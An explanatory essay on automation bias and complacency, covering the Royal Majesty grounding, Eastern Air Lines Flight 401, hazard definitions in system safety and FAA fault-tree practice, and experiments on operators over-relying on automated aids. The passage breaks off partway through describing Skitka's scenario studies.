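# Automation bias as a safety hazard and its transfer to human factors research

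## Hazards, safety assessments and the two professions

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid's output, or its silence, instead of checking for oneself. A well-documented case is the grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which ran onto a shoal about ten miles east of Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, on the night of June 10, 1995. The ship was sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard and was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. The accident caused no deaths or injuries, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

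The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), traced the ship's navigation error to a loose antenna cable. About 52 minutes out of Bermuda, the GPS receiver lost its satellite signal and switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from heading and speed without allowing for wind or current. The only signs of the change were one second of chirping and the letters "DR" and "SOL" on a small screen in the chart room, behind the console where the officers sat. The autopilot kept steering by the positions it received. Nobody noticed for more than 34 hours as wind and sea pushed the ship steadily west.

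The officers plotted the ship's position on a chart every hour, as the master required, but they took the coordinates from the same GPS receiver, so the plot could not reveal the receiver's error. The bridge also had Loran-C, an independent radio navigation system, which gave the ship's true position at the site of the grounding. The chief officer saw a buoy on radar when and where he expected the one at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes, but he did not check by eye which buoy it was. It was probably a different one, which marked a wreck. The second officer never saw the next buoy but told the master that he had, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". When lookouts reported red lights, and later blue and white water ahead, he took no action. The NTSB's finding of probable cause lists the officers' "overreliance on the automated features" of the bridge first, followed by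 poor training, faults in the bridge system's design and procedures, and the second officer's inaction.

Responsibility for addressing the over-reliance in that list now falls mostly to specialists in human factors, the discipline that studies how people perform with equipment and designs equipment to suit them. Safety engineers are commonly said to have found the hazard and handed it over. Checking that account requires historical evidence of who recognised the danger and who named it. It also requires knowing what safety engineers mean by a hazard, because their definition affects whether they would have considered automation bias their responsibility in the first place.

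### What safety engineers call a hazard

Safety engineering, or system safety, is the discipline of identifying hazards in a design and showing that their risk is acceptable. Much of its American vocabulary comes from the Department of Defense standard *System Safety* (2012), usually cited as MIL-STD-882E. It defines a hazard as "a real or potential condition that could lead to an ..." that kills, injures or does damage. The event is called a "mishap", which in ordinary language is an accident. A causal factor is a mechanism that triggers the hazard. Risk combines the severity of the possible mishap with its probability.

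A table assigns the risk level from a hazard's severity and probability. A loss of $7 million without injuries falls in the second of four severity grades, "critical", which covers losses from $1 million up to $10 million. Before the voyage, an engineer would have had to grade the hazard "catastrophic", the highest grade, because a grounding with 1,509 people aboard could kill. If the engineer also judged the mishap "remote" (unlikely, but possible in the life of the ship), the risk would be "serious", one level below the top.

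Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018), a guide to a newer method of hazard analysis, defines a hazard more strictly, as a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss under worst-case environmental conditions. They define it this way because designers have some control over the system but not over its environment. The designers of a nuclear plant cannot choose the wind direction, but they can do something about whether the plant releases radioactive material, so the release is the hazard. The handbook warns analysts against confusing hazards with their causes, and its examples of this mistake include "operator is distracted", "brake failure" and "hydraulic leak".

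On this reading, the hazard aboard the Royal Majesty was that the ship did not keep a safe distance from shoals. The loose cable and the officers' trust in the display were causal factors, and the hard sandy bottom off Nantucket was part of the environment.

Automation bias does not meet the strict definition of a hazard, for two reasons. It describes the person on watch, who is one component of the system, rather than the state of the ship. An unlucky environment is also not enough for it to do harm, because the aid must be wrong too. Relying on the GPS did not take the ship anywhere dangerous while the GPS was right. In the strict sense, then, automation bias is a cause of unsafe states. The US Naval Safety Command likewise treats latent failures as possible causes of hazards when it asks mishap investigators whether they contributed "by creating one or more hazardous conditions". Hazard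 lists and guidance still often include over-reliance as a hazard in its own right, using the word in the loose sense of any source of danger. The Department of Defense's wording allows this use, because a crew that has stopped checking is a condition that could lead to a mishap.

Whether automation bias is labelled a hazard or a cause affects how it is handled. Under the military standard, a programme must record every hazard in a tracking system, along with its risk, the measures chosen against it, proof that they worked and formal acceptance of any remaining risk. The minimum entries do not include causal factors. Safety engineers must therefore close out automation bias if it is logged as a hazard, but if it is treated as a cause, it is unclear who should deal with it.

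Safety engineering also deals with causes. Brake failure is a cause, for example, and engineers control it. Leveson and Thomas take up causes in the last step of their method, where the analyst writes scenarios to explain how unsafe control could arise. They tell analysts not to assume that operators will perform as expected or that automation will not confuse them. The Department of Defense likewise wants the search for hazards to cover human interfaces and users' knowledge and skills. Yet it also disclaims any intent "to make system safety personnel responsible for hazard management in other functional disciplines". Its examples of such disciplines include fire protection, occupational health and environmental engineering, but not human factors. These texts would permit handing automation bias over to human factors but do not require it.

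The NTSB noted that STN Atlas, the maker of the Royal Majesty's navigation system, had warned in its operating manual that operators with little to do might fail to monitor the system. Such a warning relies on the reader to control the hazard. The military standard ranks measures of this kind low, and under it engineers cannot record a hazard as eliminated through training, warnings or cautions, however extensive.

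### Functional hazard assessments and fault trees

In civil aviation the analysis starts from what a system is for. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), advises aircraft makers to begin with a functional hazard assessment, a systematic review of each function that asks what would happen if the function were lost or went wrong. The makers do this early, before the detailed design exists, and sort each "failure condition" into one of five grades: no safety effect, minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. ("Hazardous" here is only the name of a grade.)

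One function of the ship's bridge is to show the officer on watch where the ship is. An assessment of that function might look like this, with illustrative grades.

| Failure condition | Effect | Grade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No position appears | The officer sees a blank display and turns to Loran-C | Minor |
| The position is wrong and an alarm sounds | The officer must find the position by other means, perhaps close to land | Major |
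| The position is wrong and nothing indicates it | The ship may run aground with nobody trying to prevent it | Catastrophic |

The upper two grades depend on what the officer does next, so the FAA asks applicants to work out what happens if the crew respond, respond late or do not respond at all. A separate dispute arose over crew credit, which is how far an assessment may count on the crew responding correctly.

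The grade then fixes how rare the failure must be. A catastrophic condition must be "extremely improbable", on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, and no single failure may bring it about. The FAA traces the number to the British certification of Concorde in the 1960s. The British authority took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and estimated that a tenth of them came from aircraft systems, which gave 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system causes together. It then assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred possible catastrophic system failures and shared the allowance equally among them:

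10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

Two of the three factors were round-number guesses. The FAA keeps the figure because the aircraft certified under it have had an acceptable record, but warns applicants not to use it without engineering judgement.

A fault tree is one way to show that a design meets such a target. The analyst writes a failure condition at the top and works down through the events that could produce it. An OR gate means that any one of the events below is enough, and for rare events their probabilities roughly add. An AND gate means that all of them must happen, and if they are independent their probabilities multiply. Suppose the top event is "the pilots see a wrong altitude and get no warning". An AND gate below it joins "the altimeter fails" and "the warning has already failed". An OR gate below the second event joins a failed sensor, with a probability of 6 in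 10,000, and a failed horn, with 4 in 10,000, so the warning is out of action about one time in a thousand. If the altimeter fails once in a million flight hours, the top event has a probability of 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻³, or 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, which just meets the target. The FAA uses the same pair of figures to illustrate how a hidden failure and a second failure combine.

Multiplying the failure probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent. The Royal Majesty had an alarm that should have caught a bad position. It compared the GPS position with the autopilot's own dead-reckoning position and sounded if the two differed by more than 200 metres. Once the GPS receiver was also dead reckoning, both positions came from the same compass and the same speed log. Both were wrong, but they agreed almost perfectly, so the alarm stayed silent. A fault tree would show this as an AND gate with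 two failures under it, but one loose cable was enough to cause both. Safety engineers call this a common cause failure, and the FAA expects applicants to search for it.

A person is harder to fit into the fault tree. Another event under the AND gate was the officers' failure to check the GPS against anything else. An engineer can look up a failure rate for a receiver, but a rate for officers not checking the Loran-C is much harder to find. The missing check is also not independent of the receiver's reliability. The NTSB thought the officers may have dropped the old practice of using two sources because the GPS had proved so reliable over three and a half years. If so, a better receiver fails less often but makes officers less likely to check it, and an analyst who multiplies the two probabilities as if they were independent will underestimate the risk.

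The FAA defines failures and errors separately. A failure stops a part from working as intended, while an error is an omission or wrong action by the crew. Errors may cause failures or change their effects, but they are "not considered to be failures". Applicants should still include in the assessment the crew errors that they can reasonably expect after a failure. Where safety depends on the crew's response, they should also verify that the crew will recognise the warning, and the FAA refers them to pilots, engineers and human factors specialists for this.

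### Where the two professions came from

System safety grew out of American missile and aircraft programmes, and the first edition of MIL-STD-882 appeared in 1969. By 1977, the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882A* described the discipline's contribution as finding hazards early and then eliminating or controlling them. This work has to rely on evidence available before an accident happens: component failure rates, tests, the service record of similar equipment, and the judgement of experienced engineers.

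Human factors research began by studying errors people had already made. According to The Mobility Forum's *How Psychologists Helped Make Today's Planes Safer* (2022), Walter Grether and Paul Fitts built on the wartime work of the psychologist Alphonse Chapanis when they came to Wright Field in Ohio in July 1945 to form a psychology branch in the military's Aero Medical Laboratory. In 1947 Fitts and his colleague Richard Jones studied 460 errors in operating aircraft controls, which they collected through interviews and written reports. For their companion study, *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display* (1947), they gathered 270 more in reading and interpreting instruments. They asked for a detailed description of an error to help them design better instruments. The study's full title puts "pilot-error" in quotation marks. According to The Mobility Forum, Fitts and Jones held that the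 so-called errors came from a gap between how others assumed the work should be done and how pilots actually did it.

Their approach addresses half of what went wrong on the Royal Majesty. The officers overlooked two small groups of letters on a screen in another part of the bridge, and a larger display in a better place might well have prevented this. They also believed wrong coordinates that they had read correctly, which a more legible display would not have prevented.

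The two kinds of evidence do not convert easily into each other. A collection of 460 recalled errors shows which mistakes a cockpit's design can lead to, but nobody knows how many times pilots used the controls correctly, so the collection yields no probability for a fault tree. A fault tree, in turn, does not show a designer why a pilot reached for the wrong lever. Individual practitioners do work across both fields. Muniak (2023), in *From the Editor's Desk*, a column in the Journal of System Safety, wrote that people doing system safety work on a design often consider the operator's thinking and the errors that come with it.

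The two professions' different outlooks show in an argument over the Royal Majesty. The NTSB called the accident a "single-point" failure when it recommended that navigation systems compare several position receivers. Lützhöft and Dekker, writing from the human factors side in *On Your Watch*, objected that no single failure could have produced it and that accidents come from several factors, "all necessary and only jointly sufficient". This criticism is harsh, since the NTSB's probable cause had four parts, and a fault tree already represents such a combination with an AND gate. Lützhöft and Dekker's better point is that the gap between the ship's actual position and where the officers thought it was grew hour by hour. An ordinary fault tree can't show that growth because it records only whether each event happened.

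## Complacency, the earlier name for relying too much on automation

Investigators and pilots were describing the problem seen aboard the Royal Majesty more than twenty years before the ship ran aground. It became known as complacency. An early and much-cited case is the crash of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 in the Florida Everglades on the night of December 29, 1972.

### Eastern Air Lines Flight 401

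Flight 401 was a Lockheed L-1011, a new wide-body airliner, arriving in Miami from New York with 176 people aboard. During the approach, the green light confirming that the nose wheel was down and locked did not come on. The crew gave up the landing, climbed to 2,000 feet and flew west over unlit marshland while they looked into the problem. The captain told the first officer to engage the autopilot. The first officer then took out the light's lens and jammed it while trying to put it back. The captain helped him, and the second officer climbed down into a bay below the flight deck to check whether the wheel was down.

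The National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report, Eastern Air Lines, Inc* (1973) reconstructs the next five minutes largely from the flight data recorder. The L-1011's autopilot could hold an altitude, but a push of 15 or 20 pounds on the control column released that function (the aircraft's two pitch computers had different thresholds). The autopilot stayed engaged and kept steadying the aircraft's pitch, but light pressure on the column could now change it. About 288 seconds before impact, as the captain told the second officer to go below, the recorder registered a small downward jolt. The investigators thought the captain might have leaned on the column as he turned to speak. Normally, the only signs that altitude hold had been released were a light going out and the letters "ALT" disappearing from the pilots' panels.

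Both bulbs in the nose wheel light had burned out. The aircraft lost 100 feet, and half a minute passed before the crew corrected it. Then, 160 seconds before impact, one or both pilots began to reduce power. The investigators believed the pilots did this deliberately, to slow down, and probably watched only the airspeed because they thought the autopilot was holding the altitude. The aircraft began to descend. A half-second chime sounded when it was 250 feet low, but nobody mentioned the sound. A controller in Miami noticed a reading of 900 feet on his radar display and asked how things were "comin' along". The crew answered that they would like to turn back. Seven seconds before impact the first officer said, "We did something to the altitude." The crash killed 99 people, and two survivors later died of their injuries.

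The Board gave the probable cause as the crew's failure to monitor the flight instruments during the last four minutes and their preoccupation with the light. It left reliance on the autopilot out of that finding but discussed it a few pages earlier, in its analysis. There it wrote that crews rely more on automatic equipment as the equipment becomes more reliable, and that this "overreliance" leads them to supervise the flight less when more pressing tasks come up. Pilots had also testified that they depended on the autopilot to a degree "greater than anticipated in its early design and its certification". The people who designed and certified the autopilot had expected more checking than airline pilots were doing.

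The Board's report did not follow this with a recommendation about certification. In the main text, the Board asked the FAA to consider procedures for controllers to help crews when they see a marked deviation in altitude, and to hurry its rule on ground proximity warning devices, which sound an alarm when an aircraft is about to fly into terrain. Wiener and Curry (1980), in *Flight-Deck Automation*, an early NASA paper on the human side of cockpit automation, reported a dramatic fall in such crashes after Congress required the devices in 1974. Although the devices helped prevent crashes, they did not address crews' reliance on automation, and a crew that had stopped checking its altitude now had one more device to rely on.

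### Pilots' reports and NASA's definition

In April 1976 NASA began to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which let pilots, air traffic controllers and others report incidents in confidence. It received 1,464 reports in its first three months. In *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1*, Billings, Lauber and colleagues (1976) described a pattern in these reports of human factors problems created by the spread of automation in aircraft and air traffic control. They thought these problems might be more dangerous than people realised, and planned to study them.

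One report came from Miami's air traffic control centre. On May 16, 1976, its radar data processing failed for five minutes, leaving an apparently normal picture on the controllers' screens. The message meant to warn them that the display had frozen also failed. The FAA replied that new software, due at Miami the next month, would alert controllers to such faults. This remedy changed the design to address a problem that users had found, and did not require controllers to be more suspicious of their screens.

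Gawron's review of research on the subject, *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (2019), gives the ASRS's definition of complacency as "self-satisfaction" that may result in "non-vigilance based on an unjustified ...". The definition combines a feeling, a lapse in behaviour and a mistaken belief. There is good evidence of the lapse and the mistaken belief on Flight 401. Nobody watched the altimeter, and five seconds before impact the first officer asked whether they were still at two thousand feet. But the investigators' account gives no sign that the three men were pleased with themselves, and they were worried about a wheel.

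### Wiener, Curry and Bainbridge

Earl Wiener, of the University of Miami, and Renwick Curry, of NASA, thought the important question had become whether engineers should automate a cockpit function, rather than whether they could. They suspected that cockpits might already be more automated than was best. They accepted that automation had benefits, including large fuel savings, and objected mainly to the assumption that it eliminates human error.

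One of their examples was the 1979 crash of a small Swift Aire airliner. The aircraft had a device that detects a loss of engine power on take-off and automatically feathers that engine's propeller, turning the blades edge-on to the airflow, to keep the crew from shutting down the wrong engine. A broken hydraulic hose set the device off on a healthy engine. The crew then shut down the other engine, the only one still driving the aircraft, and came down in the Pacific.

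Wiener and Curry listed Flight 401 under "failure to monitor" and wrote that the crew had not noticed the autopilot disengage. According to the investigation, it was still engaged but had stopped holding the altitude, so a pilot who checked whether it was on would have found that it was. Wiener and Curry remarked that autopilots tend to fail "gracefully", so gently that the crew may not notice until the aircraft is far out of position. A Pan American 707 cruising over the Atlantic at 36,000 feet lost 30,000 feet after its autopilot disengaged in this way.

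Their direct evidence on complacency was a letter from a flight training manager. He wrote that first officers who had spent only eight or nine months on the highly automated L-1011 showed "inactivity or complacency" when they went back to the older Boeing 707 to train as captains. The airline doubled part of their training time. This was one manager's impression, with no comparison group, but he rated these pilots as conscientious and above average. If he was right, the equipment was a more likely cause than the pilots' characters.

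Wiener and Curry also conjectured that an intermediate level of equipment reliability might be "quite insidious", because it would give an impression of high reliability and leave operators unable to handle the failures that did occur. They reasoned that operators of very unreliable equipment expect failures and get good at coping with them, while operators of very reliable equipment rarely have a failure to detect. They had no data for this and presented it as a question for research.

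In the title of a paper he gave in 1981, Wiener asked whether complacency was a useful term for air safety. He described complacency as "a low index of suspicion". Because the word appeared so often in incident reports and accident analyses, he urged researchers to study complacency and look for countermeasures. His answer was therefore a provisional yes, dependent on evidence that nobody had yet collected.

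In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied the control of industrial processes, argued more generally that designers automate because they think operators are unreliable, but still leave operators to monitor the automation and take over when it fails. Laboratory studies had found that even a motivated person cannot effectively monitor a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm could do the monitoring instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails.

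Taking over from the automation is no easier, because it takes skill that needs practice, which operators don't get when the automation does the routine work, and they have to take control when conditions are already abnormal. An automatic controller can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault becomes too large. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person to step in, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

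In Bainbridge's account, the problem begins with an engineering decision, the designer's choice of which tasks to leave to people. It does not depend on the operator's attitude, because even a perfectly conscientious person would lose skill and monitor a display poorly when little changes on it.

### The 1993 experiment

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported the first experimental evidence in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. In two experiments, 40 people completed four half-hour sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. In the main task, they tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored a set of gauges for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, and the participants had to catch those themselves.

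The experimenters varied the routine's reliability. For some participants it stayed constant, with the routine detecting either 14 of every 16 malfunctions (87.5%) or 9 of every 16 (about 56%). For others it switched between the two levels every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes with the automation, participants in the constant condition were doing much worse. They caught about 33% of the malfunctions the routine missed, while those in the variable condition caught about 82%. When participants had only the gauges to monitor, they detected the failures very efficiently whether or not reliability varied.

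Wiener and Curry had wondered about the level of reliability, but in these results the large difference came from whether reliability stayed constant. Some people in the constant condition were using a routine that missed nearly half of all malfunctions, so its record gave them little reason to trust it. Bainbridge's point about quiet displays cannot fully explain the lapse either, because people had no trouble monitoring the same kind of display when they had nothing else to do. The lapse appeared when manual tasks competed for their attention, as the jammed lens did on Flight 401.

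The simulated routine failed far more often than cockpit automation does. It missed two malfunctions every ten minutes at its better setting and seven at its worse one, whereas the Royal Majesty's GPS had served its officers well for years. The experiment shows how people divide their attention when failures are common, and applying it to failures that happen once in a career requires an extra assumption. There is less reason to doubt that complacency affects experts. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), which also joined complacency and automation bias in a single theory, found complacency in both naive and expert participants and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it.

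Not everyone relies on automation too much. Gawron describes experiments by Victor Riley in which participants could choose whether to let an automated aid sort characters into letters and numbers. Only 35% of students used it under normal conditions, and 50% used it when they were busy. In a follow-up with pilots, a third kept using the automation throughout a period when it was failing.

### Overreliance in official findings

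Over the next decades, investigators moved overreliance on automation from the analysis sections of accident reports into the findings. In 1984 a Scandinavian Airlines DC-10 landed too fast and too far along a runway at New York's Kennedy airport and ran off the end. The NTSB's probable cause included the crew's overreliance on the autothrottle, which controls speed and had recently been malfunctioning. The Royal Majesty report of 1997 listed overreliance first in its probable cause. The ship's crew, like the crew over the Everglades, had trusted a device that changed mode without their noticing, but only the later report called that trust a cause.

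Investigators have since applied the same ideas to cars. In March 2018 a Tesla Model X using Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but needs a driver to supervise it, left its lane on a highway in Mountain View, California, and hit a damaged crash barrier at about 71 miles per hour. The driver, who had probably been distracted by a game on his phone, died. In its 2020 report, the NTSB included the system's steering error and the driver's overreliance on Autopilot in the probable cause. It listed the car's ineffective monitoring of the driver as a contributing factor, which had "facilitated the driver's complacency and inattentiveness".

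That last phrase implies that a design can encourage automation complacency. The Board had attributed the failure to monitor on Flight 401 to the crew's preoccupation. In the Mountain View investigation, it also asked why the car had let the driver stop monitoring, and so directed part of its criticism at the manufacturer.

### Whether complacency explains anything

By then critics had questioned whether the word had any scientific content. In *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004), Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel called complacency a folk model, along with several other popular terms. They argued that such terms replace one label with another instead of breaking the behaviour down into a mechanism, are hard to prove wrong, and are easily stretched to cover new cases. An investigator can always attribute a crew's oversight to complacency, but the evidence for the complacency is the oversight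 itself.

Aviation writing supports this charge. SKYbrary, an online aviation safety reference, lists terms that writers have used in place of complacency, including overconfidence, self-satisfaction, "low index of suspicion" and loss of situation awareness (knowing what is going on around one). The list mixes feelings with outcomes. An accident prevention bulletin from the Flight Safety Foundation (1992) suggested that quiet cockpits and wider, more comfortable seats are more conducive to complacency. A NASA ASRS bulletin warns that complacency can affect anyone, during the most routine function or the most complex task, and that it is hard to recognise because everything seems to be going smoothly. A condition described this way is also difficult to rule out.

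Sources classify the crash of Flight 401 differently. The NTSB described overreliance in its analysis, Wiener and Curry described a failure to monitor, and Gawron cites the crash as an example of task distraction. In Debra Jones and Mica Endsley's study of 143 ASRS incidents, task distraction was the most frequent reason for failures to monitor, and over-reliance on automation was a separate category. The distinction between distraction and over-reliance matters in practice because a distracted crew needs someone assigned to fly the aircraft, while a crew that trusts the autopilot too much may not look at the altimeter even when it has time.

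Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki had raised a more technical difficulty in *Attention and Complacency* (2000). Calling people complacent implies that they monitored too little, which we can judge only if we know how much monitoring would have been right. A missed failure does not prove complacency, because someone who can look at only one thing at a time will miss some failures even with the best possible strategy.

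Suppose, for example, that an operator has two gauges and can look at only one of them each minute. Gauge A shows a fault in 10% of minutes and gauge B in 1%. Each fault is visible for only one minute, and for now we assume that all missed faults are equally serious. Over 1,000 minutes there will be about 100 faults on A and 10 on B.

| Strategy | Caught on A | Caught on B | Missed in all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
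| Always watch A | 100 | 0 | 10 |
| Alternate between them | 50 | 5 | 55 |
| Always watch B | 0 | 10 | 100 |

The best strategy is to watch A all the time, and it misses every fault on B. An investigator looking into one of those faults would learn that the operator had not looked at gauge B for hours, and might well conclude that he was complacent, even though he was monitoring as well as anyone could. If a missed fault on B does more than ten times as much harm as one on A, the operator should watch B instead. Making B more reliable strengthens the case for ignoring it, so some of the decline in checking that the NTSB observed as equipment improved could be sensible.

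This objection weakens the 1993 experiment more than the accident findings. Participants whose automation varied in reliability caught far more failures while doing the same tasks, so the others had not reached a limit of human ability. But that comparison doesn't show that the others checked the gauges less often than was optimal. To show that, one would have to put a value on each missed malfunction and each lapse in tracking or fuel management, then work out how often a participant should have checked.

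We don't need to know the exact optimal amount of monitoring to say that the crews of Flight 401 and the Royal Majesty monitored too little. On Flight 401, a glance at the altimeter would have taken about a second, the ground was 2,000 feet below, and company training required one pilot to monitor the flight at all times. It is hard to see how going several minutes without an effective check could have been the best strategy. The Royal Majesty's officers could also have checked the Loran-C with little extra effort. Calling this "complacency" does not explain why the crews monitored too little.

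In *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation* (2008), Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied to the folk-model criticism. They defended the three concepts in the title, which Dekker and his colleagues had also attacked. Of the three, trust is the closest to complacency. They argued that researchers can measure such concepts through behaviour, physiological signals and people's own ratings, and that the concepts are distinct from performance. For example, a person can trust a system too much and come to no harm because the system happens to work. The concepts also yield predictions about how people will perform, so experiments can prove them wrong.

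This answers the charge of circularity when the measurement comes before the failure. The 1993 experiment meets that condition, since the experimenters set the reliability first and then counted the misses. At about the same time, Indramani Singh, Robert Molloy and Parasuraman developed a questionnaire to try to do the same for individuals. Its 20 items ask about everyday automation, such as whether cash machines save people time. Gawron recounts that Lawrence Prinzel and colleagues gave it to 40 students in 2001, and that those who scored high for complacency potential then did worse at monitoring an automated system.

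But the high scorers also did worse at tracking, which they performed by hand. Their scores correlated at 0.71 with a questionnaire about everyday lapses such as failing to notice road signs. The scale may therefore pick out people who are generally inattentive as well as people who trust machines too much. Prinzel and colleagues also divided the group at its median, which labels about half of any group highly complacent no matter how carefully its members monitor.

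Moray and Inagaki's difficulty is harder to answer. The most useful response has been to build it into the definition, so that automation complacency means monitoring an automated system less than its actual reliability warrants. An experimenter can record where people look and set the failure rate in advance. But after an accident, an investigator usually has neither a record of the crew's eye movements nor a good estimate of how often the equipment fails without warning, and has to judge from what the crew missed.

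## What automation bias means and how it was measured

By the early 1990s, cockpit computers were diagnosing faults and recommending responses, so pilots could err by following a computer's bad advice as well as by failing to monitor it. One such aid was the electronic checklist, which designers had developed to track skipped items after checklist misuse contributed to several recent accidents. In *Electronic Checklists*, Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) gave crews a simulated engine emergency and compared two kinds of electronic checklist with the usual paper one.

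The crews had to work out which of two engines was in trouble and shut it down. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, a philosophical paper that reviews the evidence, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) report that 75% of pilots shut down the wrong engine when the electronic checklist wrongly advised it, compared with 25% of those using a paper checklist. The experiment also compared crews who worked from memory with crews who worked from the list. Mosier and colleagues concluded that memorised steps, like the electronic checklist, discouraged people from gathering information.

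### The name and the definition

Kathleen Mosier, a psychologist working with NASA's Ames Research Center in California, and Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, studied the problem through the mid-1990s. In *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996) used the term "automation bias" for the errors people make when they use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut. The vocabulary comes from the psychology of judgement, where Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had shown that shortcuts that usually work also cause systematic mistakes.

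Mosier and Skitka divided the errors into two kinds. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the automated aid did not report it. The officers of the Royal Majesty made one when they assumed the ship was on course because the position alarm was silent. In a commission error, a person follows an aid's wrong advice without checking it or despite contrary evidence, as did the pilots who shut down a healthy engine on the checklist's instructions.

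The 1990s papers defined automation bias as the errors themselves, whereas Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, calls it "a flawed decision process". If the Royal Majesty's officers had relied on the GPS in the same way on an earlier voyage, when the GPS was right, they would have been biased only under the newer definition, because they would have made no error. Safety engineers need the newer definition because their job is to find a weakness before it causes an accident. Experimenters mostly count errors, which are much easier to observe than a decision process.

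Both versions require that the person could have known better. Jovchevski and colleagues make this a condition of the concept, so a pilot who follows a wrong navigation instruction may be biased if other instruments visibly disagree, but not if there is no contrary evidence. They also require that someone with the right training could recognise the contradiction with reasonable effort. The Loran-C on the Royal Majesty's bridge provided such evidence. The Miami controllers whose radar froze in 1976 are a harder case, because their screens looked normal and the warning message had also failed.

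### Eighty students and an imperfect aid

People miss events during any long monitoring task, so a count of missed events means little unless another group does the same job without the automated aid. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment that made this comparison.

Eighty undergraduates took part, half with an automated aid and half without. Each sat at a personal computer with the screen divided into quarters. In one quarter, the student used a joystick to keep the aircraft's symbol aligned with a moving target, which took the most attention. In another, the aircraft crossed a map, and the student pressed a red or blue button as it passed each waypoint. A third quarter held gauges. The student pressed the matching button if a gauge moved into its red zone, or a reset button if the gauges went red together. For those with the aid, the last quarter showed messages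 announcing each event and giving instructions for responding.

Every student completed eight trials of a little over eight minutes each, with 100 events in all. The aid handled 88 of them correctly. It failed to announce six, and for six more it gave a directive that conflicted with the gauges or the map. It was therefore about 94% reliable both in announcing events and in its directives. The experimenters told the students that the aid could fail in both ways and that all the other instruments were always accurate. Afterwards, every student in the aided group remembered that the other instruments were accurate.

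| Events | Number | Handled correctly with the aid | Handled correctly without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aid was right | 88 | 83.03 (94%) | 71.85 (82%) |
| Aid was silent | 6 | 3.56 (59%) | 5.82 (97%) |
| Aid gave a wrong directive | 6 | 2.08 (35%) | about 6 (100%) |
| All events | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The aided students missed an average of 2.44 (41%) of the six events that the aid did not announce, while the unaided students missed an average of 0.18 (3%). (Skitka's discussion gives the aided group's accuracy on these events as 65%, but the average she reports implies 59%.) The aided students followed an average of 3.92 (65%) of the six wrong directives. Only one of them followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

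The aided group still came out about 5 correct responses ahead of the unaided group overall. They gained about 11 on the 88 events where the aid was right and lost about 6 on the other 12. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) told the industry that the disparity between the groups should "set off alarm bells". The disparity was large on those 12 events, but an employer who looked only at total scores would have favored the aid.

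The scoring somewhat inflates the unaided students' totals. They seem to have done far better on the 12 special events than on the other 88, though they had no way to tell them apart. Part of the reason must be that ordinary events required the right button, while any response counted as noticing an unannounced event. Also, only students who had received a directive could make a commission error. The comparison of missed events is sounder because Skitka scored both groups in the same way.

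Students who had the aid made mistakes mostly when the aid failed, while the unaided students' mistakes were unrelated to its failures. This matters for fault trees, in which an analyst multiplies the probabilities of independent failures. The aid missed 6% of events. An analyst who assumed that students would miss 3% of those, as the unaided group did, would predict about 0.2 undetected events in every 100. There were actually 2.4, more than 13 times as many, because having the aid made students much worse at catching the events it missed.

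### Airline pilots and the fire that wasn't there

Students who take part in experiments for course credit may not behave like airline pilots. In 1998 Mosier, Skitka, Susan Heers and Mark Burdick reported on professional pilots who flew "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens have replaced most of the dials. The pilots flew simulated flights that included automation failures, one of which was a false engine fire alert.

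According to Mosier, pilots who shut down the engine after the false fire alert justified the decision by recalling several other indications of fire that the simulation had never shown. She calls this phantom memory and also reports it from a second study, of two-person crews. This is a problem for accident investigators, because a crew could honestly describe a cross-check that never took place.

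Jovchevski and colleagues note that the more experienced pilots in the 1998 study were more prone to omission errors. Mosier suggests that experience can work against a pilot in an electronic cockpit, because someone who has seen many consistent sets of readings tends to see the next set as consistent even when it isn't.

The researchers had also expected accountability to help, since people who must justify their judgements are less prone to many other biases. But making some pilots accountable for their performance made no significant difference. A later look at the results showed that pilots who said they felt accountable had checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Mosier and colleagues had described the same pattern in students and pilots. This correlation may arise because careful pilots tend to feel responsible, or because pilots who remembered checking often were more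 likely to say they felt accountable.

### Failing to look, or looking and discounting

A student who obeys a wrong directive may not have looked at the gauge, or may have looked and believed the computer anyway. The difference matters to a designer because a more prominent gauge could help only the student who hadn't looked. Skitka ran three further studies to find out which was happening, using written scenarios that gave readers both sources of information.

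Seventy students imagined flying an airliner, hearing a bang and smelling smoke. The computer reported a fire in engine 1 and recommended turning that engine off, but the gauges showed engine 1 running normally and engine 2 failing. Each student chose which engine to turn off 18 times, while Skitka varied the reliability of the computer and the gauges (50%, 80% or 90%) and the distance to the nearest airport. Each choice scored +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges. The two sources were equally reliable across the 18 choices, so a student who favored neither would average zero.

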